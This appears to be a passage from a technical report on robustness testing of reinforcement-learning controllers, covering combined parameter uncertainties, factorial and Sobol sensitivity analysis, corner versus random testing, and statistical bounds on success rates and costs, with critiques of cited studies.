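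The result for ±2° is also less impressive than it looks. Because the available commands are 4° apart, the ideal angle can be up to 2° from the nearest one. The policy learned to fly with this coarseness, so it is not very surprising that further errors of the same size did little harm. However, the spacing may not be 4°. Raz and Miller (2022), in *Test and Evaluation of AI Systems with Explainable AI and Counterfactuals*, give steps of 2° for the same descent problem, and the conference paper lists a command of −10°, which does not fit a 4° grid. With 2° steps, an error of 2° would be a whole step.

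Random errors also partly cancel. If a new error is drawn uniformly from ±2° each second, the errors typically average about 0.2° over a 35-second flight. A miscalibrated control surface, however, could keep the angle 2° too high for the whole flight. None of the six tests covers that fault, even though it lies within ±2°.

### False altitudes and the policy's reasons

The false readings did not change the vehicle's true altitude, so the early ones had little effect. Raz and colleagues also mention a possible mismatch between the reward, which depends on the true state, and the false state that the policy observes. This mismatch cannot explain the failures, because a trained policy no longer receives a reward.

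Both tests with false readings produced failures, so they are no evidence that the policy can do without a good altimeter. They also used very large errors. A reading that is always 200 meters too high could make the policy pull up late, and an engineer would need a separate test to find out whether it does.

To see why the policy behaves as it does, the team used Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP). SHAP divides a network's output among its inputs, so that the shares plus a constant add up to the output. Over about 39,000 data points from 1,000 flights, altitude had the largest influence, followed by speed. Raz and colleagues connect this with the policy's failures from high altitudes.

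The published SHAP values for one flight cast doubt on this explanation. The commanded angle ranges from −10° to 20° across the six moments they cover, but the shares of the four inputs add up to 5.58 at every one. Since the constant added to these shares is also the same each time, the output that SHAP divided up must not have changed, so these values cannot explain why the command did. Even a correct analysis of the commands would not rule out that the longer descent and thinner air could make the policy fail from a high start, whichever input it relied on most.

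A more direct check would be to remove an input. Raz and Miller propose removing the most important one, or keeping only the least important, as a counterfactual test. If altitude drives the commands, removing it should change them a great deal. In a later article, Raz, Blasch and Chang (2024) recommend such what-if tests more broadly, including unlikely situations that training left out, to find the limits within which a system is usable. The descent study also has a 2024 journal version, *Explainable AI and Robustness-Based Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning*, which Raz (2026) lists with the original eight authors and a ninth.

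### How much better could a controller be?

From the nominal start, the policy took 35.5 seconds, 31% longer than the 27.1 seconds of the optimal trajectory that Raz and colleagues computed. The optimal trajectory holds the angle of attack at −20° for more than half of the flight to descend as fast as possible, then raises it to 20° to level out. The policy dives less aggressively at first.

The 27.1 seconds is a lower bound on the time any controller can take. If the bound is correct, a better policy could save at most 8.4 seconds. The bound also applies to a controller limited to 11 angles and one decision per second, because the optimal trajectory can use any angle between −20° and 20° and change it continuously.

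The ceiling is not quite proven, though. The optimal trajectory ends exactly level, while the policy is allowed to end up to 5° off, so a controller that used this leeway might finish in less than 27.1 seconds. The team also used indirect optimization, which solves equations that every optimal trajectory must satisfy, but slower trajectories can sometimes satisfy them too. Finally, the result applies only to the nominal start. The fastest possible time from 33 km would be different, so judging the policy from there would require computing it again.

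### From test results to requirements

Raz and colleagues point out that such tests can help set requirements for the flight control system and the sensors. For example, the test with random errors suggests a requirement that the actual angle of attack stay within 2° of the command. Engineers can then divide the 2° among the components. If the angle-of-attack sensor can be off by 0.5°, the control surfaces may add at most 1.5°.

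No real vehicle could meet that requirement as it stands. In the flight that the team analyzed with SHAP, the command jumps from 0° to 20° in a single step, and the vehicle's angle differs from the command by far more than 2° until the vehicle has pitched up. The requirement therefore needs a time limit, such as "within 2° after half a second". None of the six tests made the vehicle respond slowly, so they give no basis for choosing that figure. The engineer would have to test the policy with a slow actuator.

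Faults also need time limits. In the first 20 seconds of flight, the policy can apparently cope with a moderate wrong angle for five seconds. Later in the flight, the flight control system should correct such a fault in less than five seconds, but we can't tell how much less from the tests, because every wrong angle lasted five seconds. False altimeter readings should also be corrected in less than five seconds, again by an unknown margin, because those lasting five and ten seconds both led to failures.

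Based on the tests of starting conditions, the operator should hand over control to this policy only between 28.5 and 31.5 km. An emergency at 35 km would require another controller or a better policy. The operator should also allow some margin, because limits from separate tests may not hold when a high start, a slow actuator and a poor sensor occur together.

### Starting from the accident

A project with US Army funding builds tests of this kind into a longer approval process. In September 2025, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, set out seven steps:

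1. Write the requirements.
2. Choose an algorithm and build the simulator.
3. Define the reward and the safety requirements.
4. Train the policy.
5. Evaluate it.
6. Compare the trained policies and approve one.
7. Integrate it into the full system and use it.

Developers repeat the process for each candidate algorithm, and experience in use can lead to new requirements.

The process includes a hazard analysis, which the team describes in more detail in a later paper, *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026). The analysis builds on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an established method that treats accidents as failures of control and not just as chains of broken parts. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury, and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then check whether those states could arise because a command is missing, comes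 in the wrong situation or at the wrong time, or stops too soon. Bowers and Thomas (2024) report in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* that a team applied STPA before a July 2023 flight test in which policies trained by reinforcement learning flew the XQ-58A, a large military drone.

STPA normally relies on a diagram of components and the commands that pass between them. A single network that turns sensor readings directly into motor commands has no such components inside. Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore divide the mission into phases and test the same network in each one. For a simulated delivery drone in a forest, the phases are takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing.

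Starting from losses can change what the tests measure. The descent vehicle carries passengers, but the team's problem limits only its angle of attack, not the forces on board. A vehicle that starts level, drops 27 km and ends level after T seconds must at some moment have a vertical acceleration of at least 4 × 27,000/T² meters per second squared. (The gentlest way is to accelerate downward for half the time and upward for the other half.) This minimum is 15 times the acceleration of gravity for the optimal 27.1 seconds, and nearly nine times for the policy's 35.5 seconds if that run ends level. Starting from injury to passengers would have led to a limit on acceleration, which would also have changed the ceiling on performance. With a limit of three times gravity, the descent would take at least 61 seconds.

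### A drone in wind

Senczyszyn and colleagues trained their drone for 20 million simulated time steps and then had it fly around a tree. They describe 20 rollouts for the baseline, and for the flights with a new obstacle or medium wind:

| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

In the three main tests, the drone succeeded in all 20 baseline trials, 18 of 20 with a new obstacle (a cluster of three trees) and no wind, and 11 of 20 with a wind of 9 meters per second. These samples are small, and chance alone could easily explain the two failures among the trees.

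The 2025 slides by Senczyszyn and colleagues also give 100%, 90% and 55%, but they label the condition behind the 55% "heavy wind". In the paper, 9 meters per second is medium wind, and heavy wind lowers the success rate to 40%. More seriously, the slides report that the drone kept its minimum separation from the tree in the baseline, while the paper reports that it came closer than the 0.25-meter minimum, though without an accident. If the paper is right, a policy with a 100% success rate was violating one of its own safety requirements, which the success rate alone would not reveal.

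Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 meters per second, around obstacles of constant size. This limit has the same problem as the ±4° tolerance, because failures had already occurred at that value. The highest wind without a failure was 2.25 meters per second, and the drone flew too close to the tree even in still air.

The team then added a training stage of 3 million time steps for each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. According to the slides, training with wind raised the success rate from 55% to 95%. If the new test also had 20 rollouts, which the slides do not specify, successes rose from 11 to 19, probably too large an increase to be due to chance. The paper leaves the results of retraining to future work.

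The retrained network is a new policy, so the old results for calm air and for the cluster of trees no longer apply to it. For this reason, the hazard analysis calls for a new evaluation after every such change. The 95% result is also for a disturbance that the policy has now trained on. The team's list of possible tests also includes delays of up to five frames in the sensor data, actuators that respond up to five time steps late, and fog, but the published results cover only wind and obstacles.

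## Which uncertainties matter most, and how do they combine?

Raz and colleagues tested their descent policy against unusual starts, actuator faults and false altitude readings, but mostly one kind at a time. A one-factor-at-a-time test varies a single quantity and holds the others at their nominal values. For eight quantities with two extremes each, it needs only 17 runs, including the nominal one. Any change in performance has an obvious cause, but the test gives no information about combinations.

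### Two safe changes that are unsafe together

In the toy plant x′ = ax + bu, suppose that the growth factor a, so far fixed at 1.2, is uncertain as well as the gain b. With the controller u = −1.2x, each step multiplies the error by

λ = a − 1.2b

The loop is stable as long as λ lies between −1 and 1.

| | b = 1 (nominal) | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1.2 (nominal) | λ = 0, the error vanishes in one step | λ = 0.6, the error shrinks |
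| a = 1.7 | λ = 0.5, the error shrinks | λ = 1.1, the error grows by 10% a step |

Either change alone leaves the loop stable, but together they make it unstable. Tests that varied one parameter at a time would show the loop to be stable for a up to 2.2 and for b down to 1/6. With both parameters just inside those limits, λ is almost 2 and the error nearly doubles at every step.

Changes can also cancel out. A gain of 1.5 alone gives λ = −0.6, and a growth factor of 1.7 alone gives λ = 0.5, but the two together give −0.1. Testing one factor at a time can therefore make a combination look safer or more dangerous than it is.

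### Factorial designs

A factorial design runs every combination of a few chosen levels. Suppose that a and b can each be 20% below or above nominal. The cost, again the sum of squared errors from a start of x = 1, is 1/(1 − λ²):

| | b = 0.8 | b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| a = 1.44 | 1.30 | 1.00 |

The main effect of a factor is the change in average cost when it goes from its low level to its high level. The main effect of a is zero because the average cost is 1.15 in both rows, and the same holds for b. Yet raising a adds 0.30 to the cost when the actuator is weak and removes 0.30 when it is strong. When one factor's effect depends on the level of another, the two factors interact, and here the interaction accounts for all the variation. Changing either factor alone by 20% raises the cost only to 1.06. Adding these two increases gives a predicted cost of 1.12 for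 the bad combinations, but their actual cost is 1.30.

For larger designs, analysis of variance divides the total squared variation in the results among the main effects, the interactions and the variation between repeated runs of the same combination. If an effect's share is large compared with the variation between repeats, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The drawback of testing every combination is the number of runs, which is 256 for eight factors at two levels each and more than a million for twenty. Engineers often run a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations, but then they can't tell some interactions apart. Latin hypercube sampling also varies all the factors together, though it leaves most combinations untested.

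### Sobol indices

A factorial design with two levels shows nothing of what happens between them. Sobol indices cover the whole range by dividing up the variance of performance under a chosen test distribution. Let Y be the performance measure and w₁, w₂ and so on the uncertain quantities, which vary independently. The first-order and total indices of quantity i are

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | wᵢ]) / Var(Y)

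Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[Y | w₋ᵢ]) / Var(Y)

where w₋ᵢ means all the quantities except wᵢ. To get Sᵢ, one fixes wᵢ, averages Y over everything else, and sees how much that average moves as wᵢ changes. Sᵢ is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the engineer learned the exact value of wᵢ. Tᵢ is the share that would remain if the engineer learned everything except wᵢ. The difference between the two comes from interactions.

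A high Sᵢ therefore means that measuring wᵢ more accurately will, by itself, reduce the spread of results. If Tᵢ is near zero, wᵢ can stay at its nominal value in later tests with little effect on that spread. A low Sᵢ with a high Tᵢ means that wᵢ matters mainly in combination with other quantities.

The toy plant is an example of that last case. If Y is the squared error after one step, λ², and a and b vary uniformly within ±20%, then a and b each have a first-order index of 1/7 and a total index of 6/7. Measuring the gain alone would remove only 14% of the variance on average, while measuring both would remove all of it.

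*A Framework for Approximating Perturbed Optimal Control Problems* (2024) argues that the first-order index, if one could compute it exactly, would be the better guide to which parameters to drop, because fixing a parameter leaves out its interactions anyway. This seems wrong for robustness testing, where the interactions may be the main danger. In the factorial example, both main effects are zero, so an engineer who relied on them would drop both parameters and never see the cost of 1.30.

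Estimating the indices takes many runs. One common method draws two independent sets of N settings, then makes more sets by swapping the values of one input at a time between them. For D inputs, this takes N(2D + 2) runs, the formula *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) gives for its analysis of a simulated nuclear reactor. With eight inputs and N = 1,000, that is 18,000 runs. If sensor noise also affects the result, each setting needs several rollouts, or the noise will count as another source of variance.

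The indices also describe variance, not the worst case. A parameter that matters only in one rare combination of parameter values can have a small total index and still determine whether the controller ever fails.

### Derivatives as a cheaper substitute

A derivative measures how fast performance changes as a parameter moves, but it can mislead if taken only at the nominal setting. In the toy plant, λ² is at its minimum there, so its slope is zero in both a and b, and uncertainty in either would look harmless.

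Derivative-based global measures avoid this by averaging the squared derivative over the whole range. If every input is independent and uniform, and the engineer rescales each to run from 0 to 1, then

Tᵢ ≤ E[(∂Y/∂wᵢ)²] / (π² Var(Y))

If the right-hand side is very small, the parameter contributes very little to the variance. A large value does not show that the parameter contributes much, because the bound can be loose. For the toy plant the bound is 1.74, although the true index is 0.86 and no index can exceed 1.

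Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, used such measures for a pendulum balanced on a motor-driven cart. To get derivatives, they shifted a parameter by a tiny imaginary amount ih, ran the simulation with complex numbers, and divided the imaginary part of the result by h. Without a controller, the method was accurate and up to five times faster than automatic differentiation, which computes derivatives by following each operation in the program. With a controller, it became unreliable. Their controller networks used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. The kink at zero violates the method's assumption that the system is smooth.

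### The ranking depends on the controller

Xu and Tran trained one controller on a detailed model of their laboratory pendulum and another on a simplified linear model without friction. They then ran both controllers on the detailed model and ranked its 12 parameters by sensitivity. The ranks of five of them were:

| Parameter | Controller trained on the simplified model | Controller trained on the detailed model |
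|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 1 | 2 |
| Motor's back-voltage constant | 2 | 5 |
| Friction on the cart | 5 | 9 |
| Pendulum length | 6 | 1 |
| Cart mass | 9 | 6 |

The plant is the same in both columns, so the differences come from the controllers. Sensitivity therefore depends on the whole closed loop, and an engineer who retrains a policy has to repeat the analysis. Xu and Tran suspect that one of the main reasons the controller trained on the simplified model failed in the laboratory is that the model omits friction. This is plausible, because they had only an estimate of the friction, and this controller was more sensitive to it.

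A parameter's rank doesn't show how much harm it does. Gravity is near the top of both lists, but from 80,979 simulated starting states, the controller trained on the detailed model stabilized the pendulum in 57% of cases and the other controller in 20%. These are not success rates for any fixed region, because Xu and Tran added starting states around earlier successes. A ranking is also useful only if the range for each parameter reflects its actual uncertainty, and gravity hardly varies within one laboratory.

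Xu and Tran's later study, *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026), does this explicitly. It varies the masses and the pendulum length by 1%, gravity from 9.75 to 9.9 m/s², and everything else by 50%. Xu and Tran turned to randomizing parameters in training after their first policy for swinging the pendulum up worked in simulation but broke the cart's wheels in the laboratory. To decide which parameters to randomize, they drew 10,000 settings and calculated derivative-based measures for the cart-pole without a controller. Their earlier results suggest that the ranking of parameters could change once a policy controls the cart.

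Xu and Tran randomized three motor parameters with low to moderate influence because they trusted their model and wanted to stay close to it, whereas a robustness test would start with the most influential parameters. With these three varied by up to 5%, the policy swung the pendulum up in all 100 simulated runs at the highest disturbance level. When friction at the pendulum's hinge was also varied, it succeeded in 88 of 100. Xu and Tran report that adding a parameter made the result worse, but they had also doubled the range to 10% and lengthened the period over which the variation grew, from 100 training episodes to 500. They did not test these changes separately, so it is unclear which of the three caused the drop.

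### Errors in a drone's description

Comparing different kinds of error also requires a common scale. In *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots*, Konstantaropoulos, Rehberg and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to fly many different six-rotor drones, giving it a numerical description of each drone as an extra input. They then introduced one kind of error into the description at a time. The policy tolerated moderate errors in mass and in how quickly the motors respond, but was more sensitive to errors in the motors' positions and angles.

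This ranking makes physical sense, because a motor's position and angle determine the directions in which it can push and turn the drone. Another experiment supports the ranking of the motors' response. Konstantaropoulos and colleagues trained a policy without information about response times or thrust coefficients, and it still flew 85% of the drones successfully, the same share as with the full description. They suggest that the network, which has memory, can partly infer these properties from how the drone has been moving. With no description at all, the share fell to 38%.

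The errors in the drone study were in different units (percentages of mass, seconds of response time, meters of position and degrees of angle), so their sizes can't be compared directly. Whether one centimeter is a larger error than ten milliseconds depends on how accurately the builder can measure each. The study also varied only one kind of error at a time, so it cannot show whether an error in mass becomes more serious when a motor is also tilted.

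### Sensors, actuators or dynamics?

In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) used the open-source test suite safe-control-gym to study policies that balance a pole on a cart. They trained the policies with four algorithms, without disturbances, and then disturbed either the readings, the commands or the dynamics. They disturbed the dynamics by applying a tapping force to the top of the pole. Overall, the policies tolerated disturbed commands better than disturbed readings or dynamics. The two algorithms designed for robustness did not consistently outperform the two ordinary ones.

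The details are less tidy. Each disturbance came in five shapes, and the ranking changed with the shape:

- Random noise in the readings did little harm, much like random noise in the commands.
- A two-step pulse in the readings had almost no effect even when it was very large, while a pulse in the commands or dynamics could make the pole fall.
- Sawtooth and triangle waves in the readings soon reduced performance to almost nothing.

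The effect of where a disturbance enters depends on its shape, so the result that policies tolerate action disturbances best is an average over the five shapes chosen for the tests. The units also differ, with action disturbances measured in newtons and observation disturbances in meters, radians and their rates of change.

Later tests do not confirm a general ranking. Gu and colleagues added random noise to either the sensor readings or the motor commands of a simulated running robot, using standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.15 for each. Performance dropped quickly as the noise grew, especially if training had not included noise. However, 0.1 of a joint angle and 0.1 of a motor command are not physically equivalent.

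In *OmniPiano*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite of the 2022 ranking for simulated robot hands that play the piano. Disturbed commands and wrong initial hand positions hurt performance most, while changes in friction and gravity generally hurt it less. Piano playing may leave less room for a wrong command than balancing a pole on a cart, because a finger that lands slightly to one side hits another key, while a pole can wobble and recover.

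The term "action disturbance" can cover faults with very different effects. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested seven vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. On average, the models kept 48% of their undisturbed success rate when commands were delayed and 70% when some commands were missing. Altered object dynamics had about the same effect as missing commands, while noise in the measured position of the robot's hand left the models with only 39%. These models are not ordinary reinforcement-learning controllers, but the gap between delayed and missing commands is a good reason to test the two separately.

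### Random plants and extreme plants

If combinations matter, an engineer has to choose which ones to test. In *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (November 2026) compared two ways of choosing, using a simulated car powertrain. The powertrain carries torque through shafts and gears, and the play between gear teeth, called backlash, lets parts collide when the torque changes suddenly.

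They varied six physical parameters by ±50%, along with two target levels that the output had to follow. One test used 100 random combinations. The other used all 256 corners of the parameter box, where every quantity is at one end of its range. Because there were five trained versions of each learned controller, this made 500 and 1,280 runs per learned method. The conventional controller needed no training and so has only one version. The figures below are means and standard deviations of the tracking error (the square root of the sum of squared errors over a run):

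| Controller | Random plants | Corners |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, designed from the nominal model | 0.646 ± 0.500 | 1.670 ± 1.311 |
| Learned, trained on varied plants | 0.950 ± 0.339 | 1.478 ± 0.663 |
| Conventional plus a learned correction | 0.700 ± 0.313 | 1.091 ± 0.410 |
| None | 2.033 ± 1.209 | 3.600 ± 1.711 |

Of the three controllers, the conventional one has the lowest mean error on random plants but the highest at the corners, where its mean error is 2.6 times as large. The other two controllers' mean errors rise by a factor of about 1.6. A customer who saw only the random test might well choose the controller with the largest mean error at the corners.

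Random sampling of eight quantities rarely lands near a corner. A uniform random draw has a chance of 0.2⁸, or about 1 in 390,000, of putting every quantity in the top or bottom tenth of its range. For the same reason, the corner averages are a poor guide to typical use.

Both columns report means, so neither gives the worst case, but Yonezawa and colleagues describe two opposite corners in detail. At the corner with low masses and wide backlash, the conventional controller's error was 3.38, compared with 1.19 for the combined controller. At the opposite corner, the conventional controller was the best of the three, with an error of 1.49 compared with 1.65 for the combined controller. The conventional controller's worst-case error is therefore at least 3.38, but it does not fail at every corner.

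The corner test is also a complete two-level factorial design. The 256 results for each controller would be enough to calculate the main effect of each of the eight quantities and the interaction between each of the 28 pairs. The published averages don't show which combination causes the trouble, which an engineer would need to know to fix it.

### When the worst case is at a corner

Testing the corners finds the worst case if varying any one parameter over its range, with the others fixed, never gives a higher cost than the worse of the two ends. From any point in the box, we can then move each parameter in turn to the worse end of its range without lowering the cost. These moves lead to a corner, so some corner is at least as bad as the starting point.

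The toy plant meets this condition, because its cost rises with the size of λ, and λ changes at a steady rate with both a and b. The 1.30 in the factorial table is therefore the worst cost anywhere within ±20%.

Vibration is a common reason for the condition to fail. Take a mass of 1 on a spring of uncertain stiffness k, with light damping of 0.1, and shake it with a force of size 1 at a frequency of 1. The mass swings back and forth by

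1/√((k − 1)² + 0.01)

The swing is 1.96 at k = 0.5 and 1.00 at k = 2, but it is 10 at k = 1, where the spring's natural frequency matches the frequency of the shaking. Testing only the two ends would miss this peak, which is about five times the larger end value. Since a powertrain also vibrates, its worst-case plant may also lie inside the uncertainty box.

Another reason is that a neural-network policy may handle familiar and very unfamiliar conditions better than those in between. In tests by Glossop and colleagues, a policy trained only on the nominal cart-pole had a typical error of 0.18 on that plant. The error rose to 17.3 when they multiplied the plant's parameters by 1.5, but only to 6.9 when they multiplied them by 8. After training with wide variation in the same parameters, the errors for these two changes were 0.18 and 3.6, so the larger change was now the worse one, although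 the range of plants was the same.

Before relying on corners, an engineer can at least add a run at the center of the box and some random runs inside it. If any of these is worse than every corner, the condition has failed. If none is, the runs may still have missed a narrow peak like the one at k = 1. The engineer can look for such a peak with a search that uses earlier results to choose the next test.

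The box may also contain plants that cannot exist. For example, a heavier load usually has more inertia, so a corner with high mass and low inertia may be impossible. Including that corner makes a worst-case estimate too pessimistic. Sobol indices also can't be interpreted in the usual way when quantities vary together. Data from the toy plant under its usual controller could establish that λ is near zero without determining a or b. Both could still be off by 20%, but only in the same direction, which would rule out the two combinations with a cost of 1.30.

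## What can a given number of test runs establish?

Yonezawa and colleagues tested their controllers on 100 random powertrains, and another 100 would have given somewhat different averages. Vincent and colleagues collect formulas that turn such a sample into a bound on performance under the test distribution. The engineer chooses an error rate δ, which gives a confidence level of 1 − δ. If many engineers repeated the whole test, at least a fraction 1 − δ of them would get a correct bound. With the common choice of δ = 0.05, up to one bound in twenty can be wrong, and an engineer can't tell from the data whether a particular bound is one of them.

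Because the formulas assume independent rollouts, each run needs fresh random values for its starting state, its physical parameters and its noise.

### Success rates

If a policy fails in a fraction p of rollouts, the chance that n independent rollouts all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5.8% and n = 50, that chance is 5%, and it is lower for a policy that fails more often. Fifty successes in 50 rollouts therefore support a success rate of at least 94.2%, but no higher bound, at 95% confidence.

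To show a success rate of at least s with no failures, an engineer needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln s

runs. At 95% confidence, this is 59 runs for a success rate of 95% and 299 for 99%. As a rule of thumb, n runs without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n.

If k of the runs fail, the upper limit is the highest p at which k or fewer failures would still have a chance of at least δ. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. For 95% confidence, it requires the following numbers of runs:

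| Failures in the test | Runs to show 95% success | Runs to show 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra test runs than raising the success rate to be shown. Showing a 95% success rate at 99% confidence takes 90 runs without a failure, while showing a 99% success rate at 95% confidence takes 299.

The textbook margin of error for n runs with observed failure rate p, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), doesn't work when every run succeeds. After 50 successes in 50 runs, it gives a success rate of 100%, plus or minus zero. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends Clopper-Pearson as a safe default for pass/fail results because it holds for any number of runs.

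Published limits also differ in whether they are one-sided or two-sided. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives a lower limit of 83.2% for 20 successes in 20 trials, using a two-sided interval with half of the 5% error at each end. An engineer who only wants to know how bad the policy might be can assign the whole 5% to the lower end, which raises the limit to 86.1%.

The bound applies to whatever the engineer counts as success. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance test for policies that a vendor delivers as a sealed program. One of its policies, for a simulated four-legged robot, left its task unfinished in only 1.5% of runs but broke its safety limit in 99.8%. The test therefore counts a run as a failure if either happens.

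An engineer could also bound the failure rate for each requirement separately and combine the results with a rule from *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026). The rule adds up the limits on the failure rates and adds up the error rates. For example, if a policy meets each of two requirements in at least 99% of runs, each at 97.5% confidence, it meets both in at least 98% of runs at 95% confidence. This takes 368 runs without a failure. Counting a run as a success only if it meets both requirements supports the same claim with 149 such runs, so separate bounds are worthwhile mainly when the engineer needs a guarantee for each requirement.

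### The descent vehicle's success counts

Raz and colleagues' policy for emergency descents succeeded in all 50 runs when the starting altitude varied by up to 5%. If the runs were independent, this would support a success rate of at least 94.2%, so about one flight in 17 could still fail. However, the runs were not independent, because the team chose the starts by Latin hypercube sampling, in which no two runs share an interval of any factor.

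A grid of four altitude intervals by four speed intervals shows why this matters. Suppose the policy fails in four of the 16 cells, or 25% of cases. Four independent runs would miss all the failures with a chance of 0.75⁴, or 32%. For four Latin hypercube runs, the chance depends on where the bad cells are:

- If they fill one altitude interval, one run always lands there, so the test can't miss them.
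- If they lie on a diagonal, with one bad speed interval for each altitude interval, 9 of the 24 possible shuffles miss them all. The chance is 37.5%, which is worse than for independent runs.

For 50 runs and a diagonal of 50 cells, the two chances are almost equal, at 36.8% and 36.4%. The 94.2% figure is therefore probably close, but the Clopper-Pearson bound does not guarantee it. The guarantee would have held for 50 independent random starts, but they would have been more likely to leave part of the altitude range untested.

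In the test with random errors of up to ±4° in the angle of attack, Raz and colleagues report a failure after 1,000 runs. The upper limit this result places on the failure rate depends on how they planned the test. If they planned 1,000 runs and one failed, the limit is about 0.47%. If they planned to stop at the first failure, and it came on run 1,000, the limit is about 0.30%.

The data are the same in both cases, 999 successes and then a failure. The limits differ because each depends on the chance of a result at least this good. In the planned test, such a result is at most one failure anywhere in the 1,000 runs, while in the second test it is success in all of the first 999 runs. The second result is less likely at any given failure rate, so the second test rules out more rates. If more than one of 1,000 planned runs failed, the limit would be higher than 0.47%.

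Errors within ±2° caused no failures. If that test also had 1,000 runs, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.30%, hardly different from the limits for ±4°. Smaller errors are plausibly safer on physical grounds, but a difference of one failure in 1,000 runs is very weak evidence that they are.

### A limit that most runs stay below

An engineer can bound a quantile of a performance measure such as time or tracking error. Vincent and colleagues call this quantile the value-at-risk. To find the bound, the engineer sorts the measured values from the n runs and picks one of those values.

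With 100 runs, about ten should have costs above the true 90% quantile. The fifth-highest cost is below the quantile only if four or fewer runs exceed it. The chance of that is 2.4%, so the fifth-highest cost is an upper bound on the quantile with 97.6% confidence, which meets a 95% requirement. The sixth-highest cost does not meet it, because the chance that five or fewer runs exceed the quantile is 5.8%. The 90th of the 100 costs, sorted from lowest to highest, is an estimate of the quantile but not an upper bound at 95% confidence.

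Calafiore gives the exact distribution of the share of future runs that will exceed such a bound, for costs that vary continuously. If the bound is the fifth-highest cost in 100 runs, the average share is 5/101, or about 5%. To be fairly sure, the engineer can claim only that the share is at most 10%.

If the sample is small, even its highest cost can be too low to serve as an upper bound on a high quantile. Bounding the 90% quantile takes at least 29 runs, and the 95% quantile at least 59. The table of success rates also lists 59 runs, because a run can be counted as a success when its cost stays below a limit. To check whether 95% of runs stay below a required cost, an engineer can compare the quantile bound with the required cost or count the runs that exceed the required cost. The two methods always agree.

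Neither method requires a known range of costs, because a crash that costs a million counts as just one run above the quantile.

### Averages and the worst tenth

A bound on the mean does require a known range. If every return must lie between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality gives

true mean ≥ sample mean − (b − a) × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For 1,000 returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.039. Halving it takes four times as many runs.

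A wide reward range can make the bound useless. GS and colleagues ran a simulated robot 10,000 times with slight actuator noise and found a mean reward of 26.45, but their Hoeffding lower limit on the true mean is −273.54. That margin of 300 implies that they used a range of about 20,000. With that range, reducing the margin to 5 would take 36 million runs. The same 10,000 runs bounded the failure rate quite precisely, with an observed rate of 10.9% and an upper limit of 11.6%. The Hoeffding limit applies to the mean reward, so individual runs can fall below it, although GS and colleagues describe it as the minimum reward the policy would receive.

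Vincent and colleagues use a bound equivalent to one that the statistician T. W. Anderson published in 1969. It is never worse than Hoeffding's and often better. For costs, it works as follows:

1. Calculate ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), which is 3.87% for 1,000 runs.
2. Remove the cheapest 3.87% of the runs.
3. Give that share the highest possible cost instead, and take the mean.

Hoeffding's bound has the same form, except that it assumes the removed runs had the lowest possible cost. If their costs were actually higher, replacing them adds less to the mean. With costs between 0 and 1, and an average of 0.3 among the removed runs, Anderson's margin is 0.027 instead of 0.039. It also requires only an upper limit on the cost. (For a lower bound on returns, the method replaces the best runs with the lowest possible return.)

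The bound on the conditional value-at-risk, the mean of the worst outcomes, applies the same replacement to the high-cost end of the sample. For the worst tenth of 1,000 runs, the assumed maximum cost receives 39% of the weight (3.87 of the 10 percentage points), and the 6.13% of runs with the highest costs receive the rest. With fewer than 150 runs, the bound equals the assumed maximum.

The toy plant with an actuator gain between 0.8 and 1.2 shows how much this matters. The rough proof from earlier established that its cost never exceeds 1.099. An engineer without that proof might only know that the cost stays below 10. After 1,000 runs with random gains, the typical upper bounds at 95% confidence are:

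| Measure | True value | Bound if the cost cannot exceed 1.099 | Bound if the cost cannot exceed 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% quantile | 1.049 | 1.051 | 1.051 |
| Mean | 1.020 | 1.024 | 1.37 |
| Mean of the worst tenth | 1.055 | 1.07 | 4.5 |

A mathematical proof of even a loose limit on cost can thus make a sampled test much more informative. Without one, engineers can often get a limit by multiplying the highest possible cost of a single step by the number of steps. Vincent and colleagues also suggest clipping, which means counting any cost above a chosen value as that value. Clipping always supplies a limit, but the resulting bound applies only to the clipped cost and doesn't show how far the worst runs exceed the chosen value.

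The mean return is harder to bound if a task has no fixed end, because a finite run cannot show the full return, as Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards after step 200 carry 13% of the total weight. If rewards are never negative, ignoring these later steps can only lower the return, so a lower bound from the shortened runs remains valid. Otherwise, the engineer has to allow for the worst possible rewards in the missing steps. Gan and colleagues instead estimate the missing part with a learned model of future returns. This gives a range for a single return, but the guarantee is only asymptotic and depends on how good the model is.

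### Checks on simulated robots

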